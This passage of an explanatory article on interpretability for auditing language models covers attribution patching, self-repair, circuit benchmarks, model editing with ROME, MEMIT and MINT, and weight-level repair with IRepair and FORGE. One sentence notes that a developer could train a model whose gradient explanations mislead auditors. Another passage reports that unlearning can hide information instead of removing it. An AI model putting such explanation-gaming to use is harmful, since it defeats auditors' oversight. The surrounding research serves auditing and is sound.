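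Attribution patching also gives both components a score of zero, because y is flat when the sum is above 1. These scores match patching exactly, so improving the estimate would not reveal that a and b produce the reply. Integrated gradients do better if a and b move together from zero. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each component scores 0.5. If only one component moves, its score is zero.

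Language models have this kind of redundancy. A well-studied case is indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers are mainly responsible for this prediction, but if a researcher disables them, backup heads take over. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

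*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distorts the scores. Patching each group by itself gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so an auditor using that ranking would have picked the backups. Repeating the test with various later components held at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60.

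Testing every group of components is impossible, since even 30 components form more than a billion groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program, JuntaLearner, to find the groups whose removal does the most damage. It starts with large groups, which reveal effects that depend on several components, and then moves to smaller ones to separate their members. The researchers judge the resulting circuits partly by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. An auditor could use the same subtraction to recognise a layer that produces every "yes", including the correct ones.

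JuntaLearner beat EAP-IG on this measure over five tasks and three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues claim only that it does at least as well as exact patching of one head at a time. They tested only attention heads, and their final ranking relies on adjustments they describe as engineering choices.

### Self-repair inside an attention head

Compensation can also happen within a single head, as Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) showed in *GIM*. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the first token's attention score, softmax moves its share to the second token, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores.

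The gradient for an attention score is s(v − o), where s is the token's share of the attention, v is its value's effect on the model's output, and o is the average effect over all the tokens, weighted by share. For the first token, the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. It is zero whenever the tokens that receive attention carry the same information.

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and alters the backward pass in three ways:

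- It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third token's share is 0.9% normally and 6.3% at the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues used. The third token has a different value, so the gradient no longer cancels so completely.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as fixed. Layer normalisation rescales activations to a standard size, so it can amplify what remains after a researcher removes a component.
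- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as attention shares and values.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion weights, using tasks such as fact-checking and detecting hate speech. They removed the highest-scoring items cumulatively and measured how much the output changed. When they scored internal activations, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones. When they scored input words, GIM did best in most combinations of model and task, by varying margins. On one fact-checking set, it scored 0.62 for the smallest Llama model, compared with 0.60 for AttnLRP, a method based on relevance propagation, and 0.28 for integrated gradients. On the smallest Gemma model, integrated gradients did best, with 0.47 to GIM's 0.42.

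The temperature change sometimes made the scores worse on one Qwen model, and Edin and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also concede that they haven't shown that correcting self-repair caused the improvements, since a higher temperature affects the gradient in other ways too.

The correct score for a component depends on what the score is for. Their work compares redundant components to two members of a firing squad who shoot at once. Each is responsible for the death, although the prisoner would have died even if only one had fired. They would give no credit to a component that begins to contribute only after another is removed. This rule is sensible for explaining why a model gave a particular reply, but an auditor planning a repair also needs to know about the backups, because they may restore the fault.

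### Choices that change the ranking

An auditor can also change the ranking by choosing a different baseline, even if the model stays the same. For y = min(1, a + b), integrated gradients give each component a score of 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (0, 1), both components score zero because y equals 1 along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

The choice of partner prompt matters in the same way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), point out that the partner prompt largely defines the task, and that the output metric defines it as well. If the partner prompt replaces a name in the "Mary and John" sentence with a random one, the patch tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name in the first place.

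Researchers also differ on whether to replace a component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, its average over many prompts, or zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every prompt, and later layers rely on it. Setting it to zero could ruin the model's output, so the neuron would get a high score for any fault. Patching it from a partner prompt would replace 5 with 5 and give a score of zero. The second result is more useful for locating a fault, since the neuron doesn't distinguish failing prompts from normal ones.

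Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, changing only the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. It also identifies constructing matched prompts as the main practical obstacle to using these methods on ordinary data. An auditor working from real complaints would have to write a matching prompt for each one.

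### Scores that ignore the model

An attribution can look convincing even if it barely depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps meant to show which pixels influenced an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, changed little. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, so they looked plausible whatever the network had learned.

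*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into learned features. An automatic measure of how easily people could interpret those features gave similar results for trained models and models with random weights. The result concerns features rather than gradient scores, but it affects any audit that uses such features as its components.

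Attribution patching is less likely to fail in this way, because both the gradient and the change in activation depend on the weights. An auditor can still run the randomisation test, which takes little compute, but passing it would show only that the weights affect the scores. This is also true of the misleading scores for GPT-2's backup heads.

### What theory rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a rich family of functions, such as neural networks.

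The proof concerns questions about a model's behaviour near a particular input, such as whether raising one feature slightly would raise the output. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1 as x moves from a baseline of 0 to an actual input of 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But at x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, so the score cannot show which way the output would move.

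For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that in the worst case, the sensitivity and specificity of a test based on these scores add up to at most 1, the same total as guessing by coin toss. The theorem doesn't show that integrated gradients perform this badly on typical language models, and it doesn't cover plain gradients or activation patching, which are not complete. An auditor who wants to know how the output responds to a small change can instead make the change and run the model again.

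All of this assumes that the developer is not trying to deceive anyone. A developer who is can train a model so that its gradient explanations are misleading while its outputs stay almost the same.

### How closely do gradient scores match patching?

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching of every connection in GPT-2 small. They used each method to build circuits of increasing size and measured each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the whole model.

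| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Patching passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8, but trail patching up to 500 connections |
| Later year | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a number above 41 | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
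| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 connections; the other methods don't |
| Word category | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 connections, the best version of EAP-IG reaches 1, EAP gets halfway, and patching falls short of EAP-IG |

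The shortfall on the indirect-object task appeared when Hanna and colleagues measured effects by the gap between the model's scores for the two names, but not when they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. EAP failed on verb agreement largely because it underrated one connection, between the input and the first feed-forward block.

EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But when Hanna and colleagues ranked all the connections, EAP's ranking was closer to patching's. EAP-IG did better only in about the first 50 places, and its average error was barely smaller than EAP's. EAP-IG is therefore better at finding a set of connections that can perform a task than at measuring each connection's contribution. An auditor who blames a single component needs that measurement to be accurate.

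A circuit can also contain nearly all the right components and still be unfaithful to the model. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in the manually derived indirect-object circuit had 0% faithfulness.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark extends these comparisons to four kinds of task and to larger models. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot it against size. Their main measure of how well a circuit explains a model's behaviour is the circuit-model distance, which is the area between that curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. The table gives this distance for some of the methods, including a later entry by Nikankin and colleagues that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

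| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
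| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | no result |

EAP-IG had the best average, though plain EAP beat it on the last two tasks. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Selecting whole components did worst of the gradient methods, probably because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections. On the harder science questions, this approach was barely better than random.

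The replacement value mattered here too. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP's distance was 0.03 when the replacement values came from partner prompts and 0.29 when they were averages. The benchmark itself tests circuits with partner prompts, which favours methods that use them.

In most of these tests, nobody knows the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to perform the indirect-object task using a circuit they had specified. They measured how often each method scored a connection inside the circuit higher than one outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. A slower version of EAP-IG got 0.81, the standard version 0.71 and EAP 0.73, while exact patching got only 0.28. This is the most direct evidence that gradient scores can locate the right connections, but it comes from a single artificial model.

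The distances in the table can make a method look more useful to an auditor than it is. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections localise very little, but they make up half of the range of sizes. Nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by that point, so these circuits add little to the distance and lower the overall score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise the measure for this and propose one that gives small circuits more weight. The benchmark also uses tasks that the models generally perform well, and Mueller and colleagues did not plant any faults, so it tests whether a method can locate a skill rather than a fault.

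Later entries have made modest gains. Arad and colleagues report that three teams submitted eight methods in 2025. One team averaged the scores from several methods, which reduced the distance on multiple-choice questions in Qwen from 0.05, the best earlier result, to 0.04. Nikankin and colleagues found that the scores of some connections changed sign between samples of prompts, and removed those connections. This worked well on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama their distance was 0.45, three times that of EAP-IG.

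*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reported results comparable to EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner on the benchmark's public test questions without tuning it. They report a smaller distance than that of the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, and a lower ratio of damage on other tasks to damage on the target.

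## What does a successful repair prove?

Retraining layer 15 fixed the tutoring chatbot, but retraining another layer might have worked too. Experiments with several repair methods show that a repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis.

### Writing in a new answer

Model editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular question. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. ROME treats W, the second table of weights in a feed-forward block, as a memory. The input to W is a list of numbers, k, which serves as a key, and the output, Wk, is the value stored under that key.

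To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher would:

1. Choose a layer and record the key k* at the last token of "The Space Needle", averaged over several contexts.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token.
3. Average kkᵀ over the keys from a sample of ordinary text to get a table, C, that describes which keys are common.
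4. Replace W with a new table, Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the researcher wants and the one the model has. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines which inputs receive the correction, and C⁻¹ makes the correction smaller along directions common in ordinary text. Dividing by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* makes Ŵk* equal v* exactly. The change is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

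Suppose W and C both leave any pair of numbers unchanged, k* is (1, 0) and v* is (0, 1). After the edit, the key (1, 0) gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k*, so it still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), because it partly overlaps with k* and receives 60% of the correction.

ROME finds a value that produces the new answer and makes the chosen layer output that value. Nothing in its formula represents the reason for the old answer. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer, but researchers dispute whether tracing predicts where an edit will work.

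MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If it edits five layers, the first closes a fifth of the gap between the current and desired activations, the next closes a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. A successful MEMIT edit therefore can't show that any one of those layers stored the fact.

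MINT makes smaller changes, usually to one or two neurons. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, designed it for models that write code. When a model's top choice for the next token is wrong, MINT scores the neurons by combining their activations with their gradients and shortlists the ten highest. For each of these, it computes new weights:

r′ = (r + αs)/(1 + α)

Here r is the neuron's current weights, s is the direction from the wrong token to the right one, and α is the strength of the patch. MINT simulates each patch, applies the most helpful one, and repeats until the right token ranks first or it has patched five neurons.

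Gu and colleagues distinguish the neurons that cause a failure from those that can correct it, and they patch the second kind. They note that program repair is different because the line that causes a bug is also the line to fix.

### What the usual tests miss

Researchers usually test an edit on the edited question (reliability), on paraphrases of it (generalisation), and on unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same (locality). Some call locality "specificity", but this differs from the specificity of an audit, which is its ability to clear healthy models.

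The results depend on how researchers collect the model's answers. Many tests use teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. A model that gets the first word wrong still sees the correct first word before predicting the second, and it doesn't have to end the answer itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the standard tests with a realistic one in which the model writes its own answer. The table gives success rates for single edits to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. ZsRE and QAEdit are sets of factual questions.

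| Method | ZsRE, standard → realistic | QAEdit, standard → realistic | QAEdit paraphrases, standard → realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% → 74% | 96% → 59% | 74% → 41% |
| MEMIT | 95% → 69% | 93% → 55% | 79% → 45% |
| MEND, which learns to turn gradients into edits | 97% → 29% | 94% → 33% | 90% → 33% |
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 100% → 56% | 100% → 61% | 97% → 56% |

The standard tests also ranked the editing methods incorrectly. On ZsRE, MEND scored slightly higher than ROME in the standard test but less than half as high in the realistic one. On QAEdit, fine-tuning beat ROME on both the edited questions and their paraphrases.

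Testing edits one at a time can miss damage that builds up across edits. Each ROME edit slightly changes the output for overlapping keys, so later edits can disturb earlier ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that editing methods broke down within 1,000 successive edits. Damage can appear much sooner. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, MINT corrected every wrong token in a command for submitting a computing job, but the repaired model then made a mistake on a token it had previously predicted correctly.

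A repair may also hide information without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, studied models trained to forget certain facts. They retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. This recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. Retraining would be very unlikely to restore the other facts if the information had been removed, so brief retraining is a useful test of whether a repair will last.

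### Does the repair depend on the location?

If a repair works because the diagnosis was right, the same repair in the wrong place should fail. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing MINT's attribution scores with random numbers, and MINT still consistently solved the failures it targeted. The random scores did change the results on related prompts, where the repair should carry over.

The table gives the change in accuracy on related prompts, where higher is better, followed by the change on unrelated prompts, where zero is best. The repairs replaced one code token with another, such as "return" with "break".

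| How MINT shortlisted neurons | CodeGen-2B | StarCoder2-3B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | 0.675 / 0.156 | 0.476 / 0.058 | 0.273 / 0.053 |
| Activations only | 0.556 / 0.183 | 0.616 / 0.121 | 0.306 / 0.078 |
| Random scores | 0.008 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.001 |

Success on the original failure is therefore no evidence that MINT chose the right neurons, though success on related prompts is some evidence. This affects how to read MINT's headline results. For example, StarCoder2-3B's share of correct tokens on a set of Python tasks rose from 81% to 94%, but Gu and colleagues measured that gain on the same examples that supplied the right answers. The table also shows that gradients weren't essential. Repairs that chose neurons by activations alone carried over better to related prompts in two of the three models, though they also affected unrelated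 prompts more.

IRepair provides a different test of location. Imtiaz and colleagues trained the block with the largest gradient norm at each step, using a loss that combines two goals:

loss = α × (loss on acceptable responses) + (drift from the original model on ordinary text)

They set α to 0.5 and used 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic responses. They then ran 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text and scored the responses from 0 to 100 with an automatic toxicity detector. To find out whether the choice of block mattered, they tried two variants. In one, they chose the block with the highest average gradient norm at the start and trained only that block. In the other, they trained the block with the lowest norm at each step. The table compares the toxicity scores, where lower is better.

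| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 41.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 15.0 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Training the whole model, with a drift penalty | 13.9 | 5.2 | 37.9 |
| IRepair, highest block at each step | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Highest block at the start, then fixed | 39.0 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
| Lowest block at each step | 42.1 | 47.3 | 40.9 |

The auditor's five-step procedure corresponds to the fixed variant, which barely reduced toxicity in two of the three models. It worked in GPT-2 XL, where the top block scored 28% higher than the next, compared with 8% in GPT-2 Large and 6.5% in GPT-Neo. But training all of GPT-2 XL, without localisation, reduced toxicity almost as much.

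The fixed variant's failures don't prove that the toxicity comes from outside its block. GPT-Neo's perplexity rose only from 14.6 to 14.9 under this variant, which suggests that training stopped before it had changed the model much. The failure of repair in the block with the lowest gradient norm doesn't confirm the diagnosis either, because small weight changes in such a block reduce the training loss less, wherever the toxicity comes from.

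Imtiaz and colleagues didn't try choosing a random block at each step, which would have shown how much of the success came from switching between blocks. They also used a single seed and chose a learning rate for IRepair 50 times the one for direct preference optimisation. IRepair is still a promising repair tool, but the case for using it to diagnose a faulty block is much weaker.

### Repairs in two different places

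Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, separate localisation, editing and verification, so that a researcher can change the edit while keeping the rest the same. Their localisation step finds a position in the generated text and leaves open which component is responsible. For each prompt, FORGE does the following:

1. Generate a continuation, scoring its toxicity after every token, and stop at the first score above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
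2. Delete each of the last five tokens in turn, and pick the one whose removal lowers the score most.
3. Try the model's 30 likeliest tokens in that position and sort them into toxic and acceptable. The likeliest acceptable token becomes the replacement.
4. Edit the weights so that the model prefers the replacement to the likeliest toxic tokens.
5. Generate the continuation again, and undo the edit if its toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

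It then moves along the text and repeats the process, with up to 15 repairs per prompt.

Hsu and colleagues tried the fourth step in two places. One version edits the output head, the table that converts the model's final activation h into a score for each token. It looks for a small change to the table that satisfies:

(w_safe − w_toxic)ᵀh ≥ 0.1

Here w_safe and w_toxic are the rows of weights for the two tokens. If the safe token scores 2.0 and the toxic one 2.6, the gap is −0.6, and the edit must raise it to at least 0.1. Further constraints protect the model's top choices on neutral prompts and at positions already repaired. The other version edits feed-forward weights in the middle and later layers. Its method is related to ROME and MEMIT, and it avoids directions common in ordinary text.

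They repaired five models using a few dozen prompts each, then tested them on 1,886 other prompts that mention gender or sex. They measured bias by adding up the absolute differences between each group's average toxicity and the overall average. Two groups with average toxicity of 0.3 and 0.1 would give a bias of 0.2. The table gives the reduction in bias, followed by the increase in perplexity. LoRA, the comparison method, trains small added matrices of weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

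| Model | LoRA | FORGE, output head | FORGE, feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 77% / 27% | 72% / 7% | 94% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% / 108% | 79% / 7% | 78% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% / 21% | 88% / 6% | 78% / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7% / 69% | 80% / 20% | 99.5% / 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21% / 188% | 70% / 12% | 99% / 11% |

Both versions removed at least 70% of the bias in every model, despite editing different parts. An auditor who had tried only one might have attributed its success to the particular part she edited.

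Hsu and colleagues also switched off feed-forward blocks at intervals through two of the models to see which blocks toxicity depended on. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect peaked between 91% and 97% of the way through the model. The feed-forward edits went no deeper than 67%, yet they removed 78% of the bias. Location may still affect how well a repair works, since the output-head version did better in Qwen2.5-3B and the feed-forward version did better in Llama-3.2-1B, where the effect peaked at 67%. Two models aren't enough to establish that pattern.

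Fine-tuning all the weights also reduced bias by 84% to 97%, but it raised perplexity by 407% to 29,620%, and the repaired models largely lost the ability to write. In GPT-2, stopping the training once perplexity had risen by about 20% prevented this and still removed 83% of the bias, so training for too long caused much of the damage.

Regenerating the whole text after each edit is a better test than feeding the model the correct answer, because it catches an edit that replaces one toxic word but causes another later on. However, FORGE's guarantees apply only to the prompts it repaired. An edit can raise toxicity by up to 0.02 and still pass, so 15 edits could in principle raise it by 0.3. The mathematical guarantee for the output head also assumes that the activation h stays the same. The paper is inconsistent about how many prompts it repaired, giving 9 of 42 for GPT-2 in one place and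 36 to 40 for each model in another.

### Repairing known damage

Nobody knows what a toxic model's weights would have been without the fault. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, therefore damaged working models so that they could compare the repaired weights with the originals. They used versions of BERT, PubMedBERT, SmolLM2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 with 70 million to 500 million weights. The models had to complete sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold".

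In the main experiment, the planted fault changed 64 columns of a feed-forward table in each of two layers. It pushed the model towards words of hesitation and away from the answers. An outside language model then tried to repair the damage. It could inspect the damaged model's outputs, activations and weight statistics, and test up to five edits on 32 validation questions. Its tools didn't show it the original weights, and it was told not to look for them, but no secure barrier would have stopped it.

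The repairer chose the layers, columns, direction and strength of each edit, and ordinary software carried it out. The main operation was a projection:

W_repaired = W_damaged − αUUᵀW_damagedM

U contains the direction to remove, M selects the columns, and α is the strength. When α is 1, the selected columns lose their entire component in that direction.

Bolla and colleagues illustrate the effect with a column of weights that was originally (1, 2). Damage adds (3, 0), making it (4, 2). Projection then removes the whole horizontal part, leaving (0, 2). If the large horizontal part was blocking the right answer, the model's behaviour recovers, but the column has also lost the 1 that belonged there. They measure the remaining error by dividing the column's distance from its original weights by the size of the damage, which gives 1/3 here. A score of 0 would mean full restoration, and the damaged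 model scores 1.

The table gives the main results for Pythia, averaged over three versions of the damage.

| Pythia | Correct completions | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.31% | 0 |
| Damaged | 0% | 1 |
| Fixed projection | 66.15% | 0.073 |
| Language model's choice, after feedback | 65.62% | 0.073 |
| Projection with a direction taken from the weights alone | 0% | 0.390 |
| Automatic search with five trials | 0% | 0.482 |

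The language model did no better than a fixed rule, so the projection explains most of the repair's success. The rule does some localisation, since it compares each layer's output at the answer with its output over the preceding text and edits the two layers where the difference looks most abnormal. The automatic search failed completely, so the choice of edit mattered. But finding the right layers wasn't enough. The method that took its direction from the weights chose the damaged layers in the recorded trials, and the edited model still got every question wrong.

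A repair can also succeed while leaving the fault in place. In SmolLM2, the damage reduced accuracy from 75% to 2%. LoRA raised it to 87% by compensating for the planted damage without removing any of it. The weight error was 1.01, so the model was slightly further from its original state than before the repair. Projection reached 74% with a weight error of 0.07. An auditor who judged these repairs by the target task alone would choose LoRA. However, LoRA also raised perplexity on technical sentences from 66 to 184, while the chosen projection left it almost unchanged.

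A narrow test can miss the fault. BERT's accuracy on the standard questions was 65.6% before the damage and 65.1% after. When Bolla and colleagues changed the sentence structure and the distracting details, the original model scored 53% and the damaged one 13%.

### When feedback helped

Feedback sometimes made a large difference. In one Qwen session, the language model's first edit solved 12.5% of the validation questions. After feedback, the model kept the same two layers and columns but changed the direction of the projection, and the score rose to 78%. On the final test, the first edit solved 6 of 64 questions and the revised edit solved 49. This one session accounts for the whole rise in Qwen's three-session average, from 54% to 77%.

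Feedback also helped when the damage to SmolLM2 was wider than the first edit covered. With 256 damaged columns, extending the edit to more columns raised the score from 10 to 47 out of 64. With four damaged layers, editing all four raised it from 12 to 49. In three other sessions, feedback left the score at 48 in one and lowered it from 49 to 47 in the other two. These five sessions used a single seed, so they show that feedback can help, but not how often.

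In a further experiment, Bolla and colleagues damaged an attention head, the scale of two feed-forward tables and a set of feed-forward columns at once. Accuracy averaged 25% over the five models, and repairs limited to feed-forward columns did not raise it. Given a tool for each kind of damage, the language model identified the damaged locations in all 15 cases and raised accuracy to 71%. A simple script that tried the same three candidate edits got the same result. The correct diagnosis helped, but the repair also depended on having suitable tools.

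Planted damage of this kind suits projection, because it lies in a few directions that projection can remove. Faults from training were much harder to repair. Bolla and colleagues produced some by fine-tuning four of the models on unrelated text, on wrong labels, or with too high a learning rate. For each type of fault, scripted edits changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, while LoRA raised it to between 72% and 77%.

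Bolla and colleagues also tried projection on models without planted damage, using 24 questions with four framings each. Pythia originally answered 10 of the 96 versions correctly. They selected edits on separate validation questions, and after these edits Pythia answered 8, 5 and 5 versions correctly in three trials.

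## Does localisation show where to repair?

FORGE's edits removed bias from two different parts of a model, and MINT fixed its target failures even with randomly chosen neurons. A localisation score might still mark the best place for a repair. To test this, researchers make the same repair in many places and check whether it works best where the score is highest.

### Editing one fact at many layers

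Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran this test on causal tracing. They used GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion weights) and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the right answer through the feed-forward blocks, then used ROME to write in a false answer at each of nine layers. For example, an edit might change GPT-J's answer for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

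They compared two numbers for each fact and layer:

- tracing effect = (P*ᵣ − P*) / (P − P*)
- rewrite score = (Q′ − Q) / (1 − Q)

P is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* in the noised run, and P*ᵣ in the run with a restoration. Q and Q′ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit. If noise cuts the probability of "Spain" from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoring a layer raises it to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.99, the rewrite score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

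In GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily it could be edited was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the facts with the highest tracing effects at layer 6 would be the easiest to edit there.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The tracing effect for each fact explained 1.6% on its own, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

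### Could the test have missed a link?

The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation probably comes from the last layer tested. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer, and where nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict.

The other results counter this objection. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one or five layers, methods whose success varied more. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the right answer, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it gave when noise was added to the subject. In a fifth task, which they call fact forcing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it resembles causal tracing more closely than the other tasks.

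The table gives the share of variation explained in some of these tests.

| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false answer | MEMIT | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Insert a false answer, tested on paraphrases | ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erase the right answer | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
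| Strengthen the right answer | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Much of the variation in the paraphrase test was unexplained, and tracing accounted for only another 2.4 percentage points of it. For rewrite scores, tracing added at most 3.2 points, on the fact-forcing task. Some of these gains are statistically significant, but they are too small to help choose a layer.

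Another possible objection is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. Hase and colleagues therefore picked out the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing raised the explained share only from 92.7% to 92.9%. They got similar results with a second set of questions, with GPT-2 XL, with a wider tracing window, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

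The study covers short factual prompts in two models, the larger of which is small by current standards. It also doesn't test gradient scores. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch, so even a perfect estimate could share patching's weakness as a guide to editing. Gradient norms measure something else and need to be tested separately.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to a running total. If the layers that recall a fact add 3 to the score for "Spain", an edit elsewhere that adds 5 to the score for "Sweden" will change the answer without changing those layers.

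They present this as a hypothesis and point out a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a model's layers seriously damages it, so it is surprising that an edit works at so many depths.

On this account, tracing shows which activations carry the answer during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Either finding can be correct without supporting the other. This undermines the common practice of checking a localisation by editing the chosen component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues list many studies that do this, including the work on knowledge neurons. The check doesn't show whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere.

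They still see some use in causal tracing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's activations there than at other tokens. But for choosing a layer, they found it better to ignore the tracing result for the individual fact and always edit an early or middle layer.

### Neurons that are easy to find but hard to use

Gradient methods can consistently find the same neurons without giving a researcher much control over the model. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron search, which uses integrated gradients, to grammar. They studied how BERT chooses between words such as "that" and "those" in sentences like "Carl cures those horses". Grammar suits this test because each sentence has one clearly wrong alternative, whereas a question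 about Canada's capital has many wrong answers.

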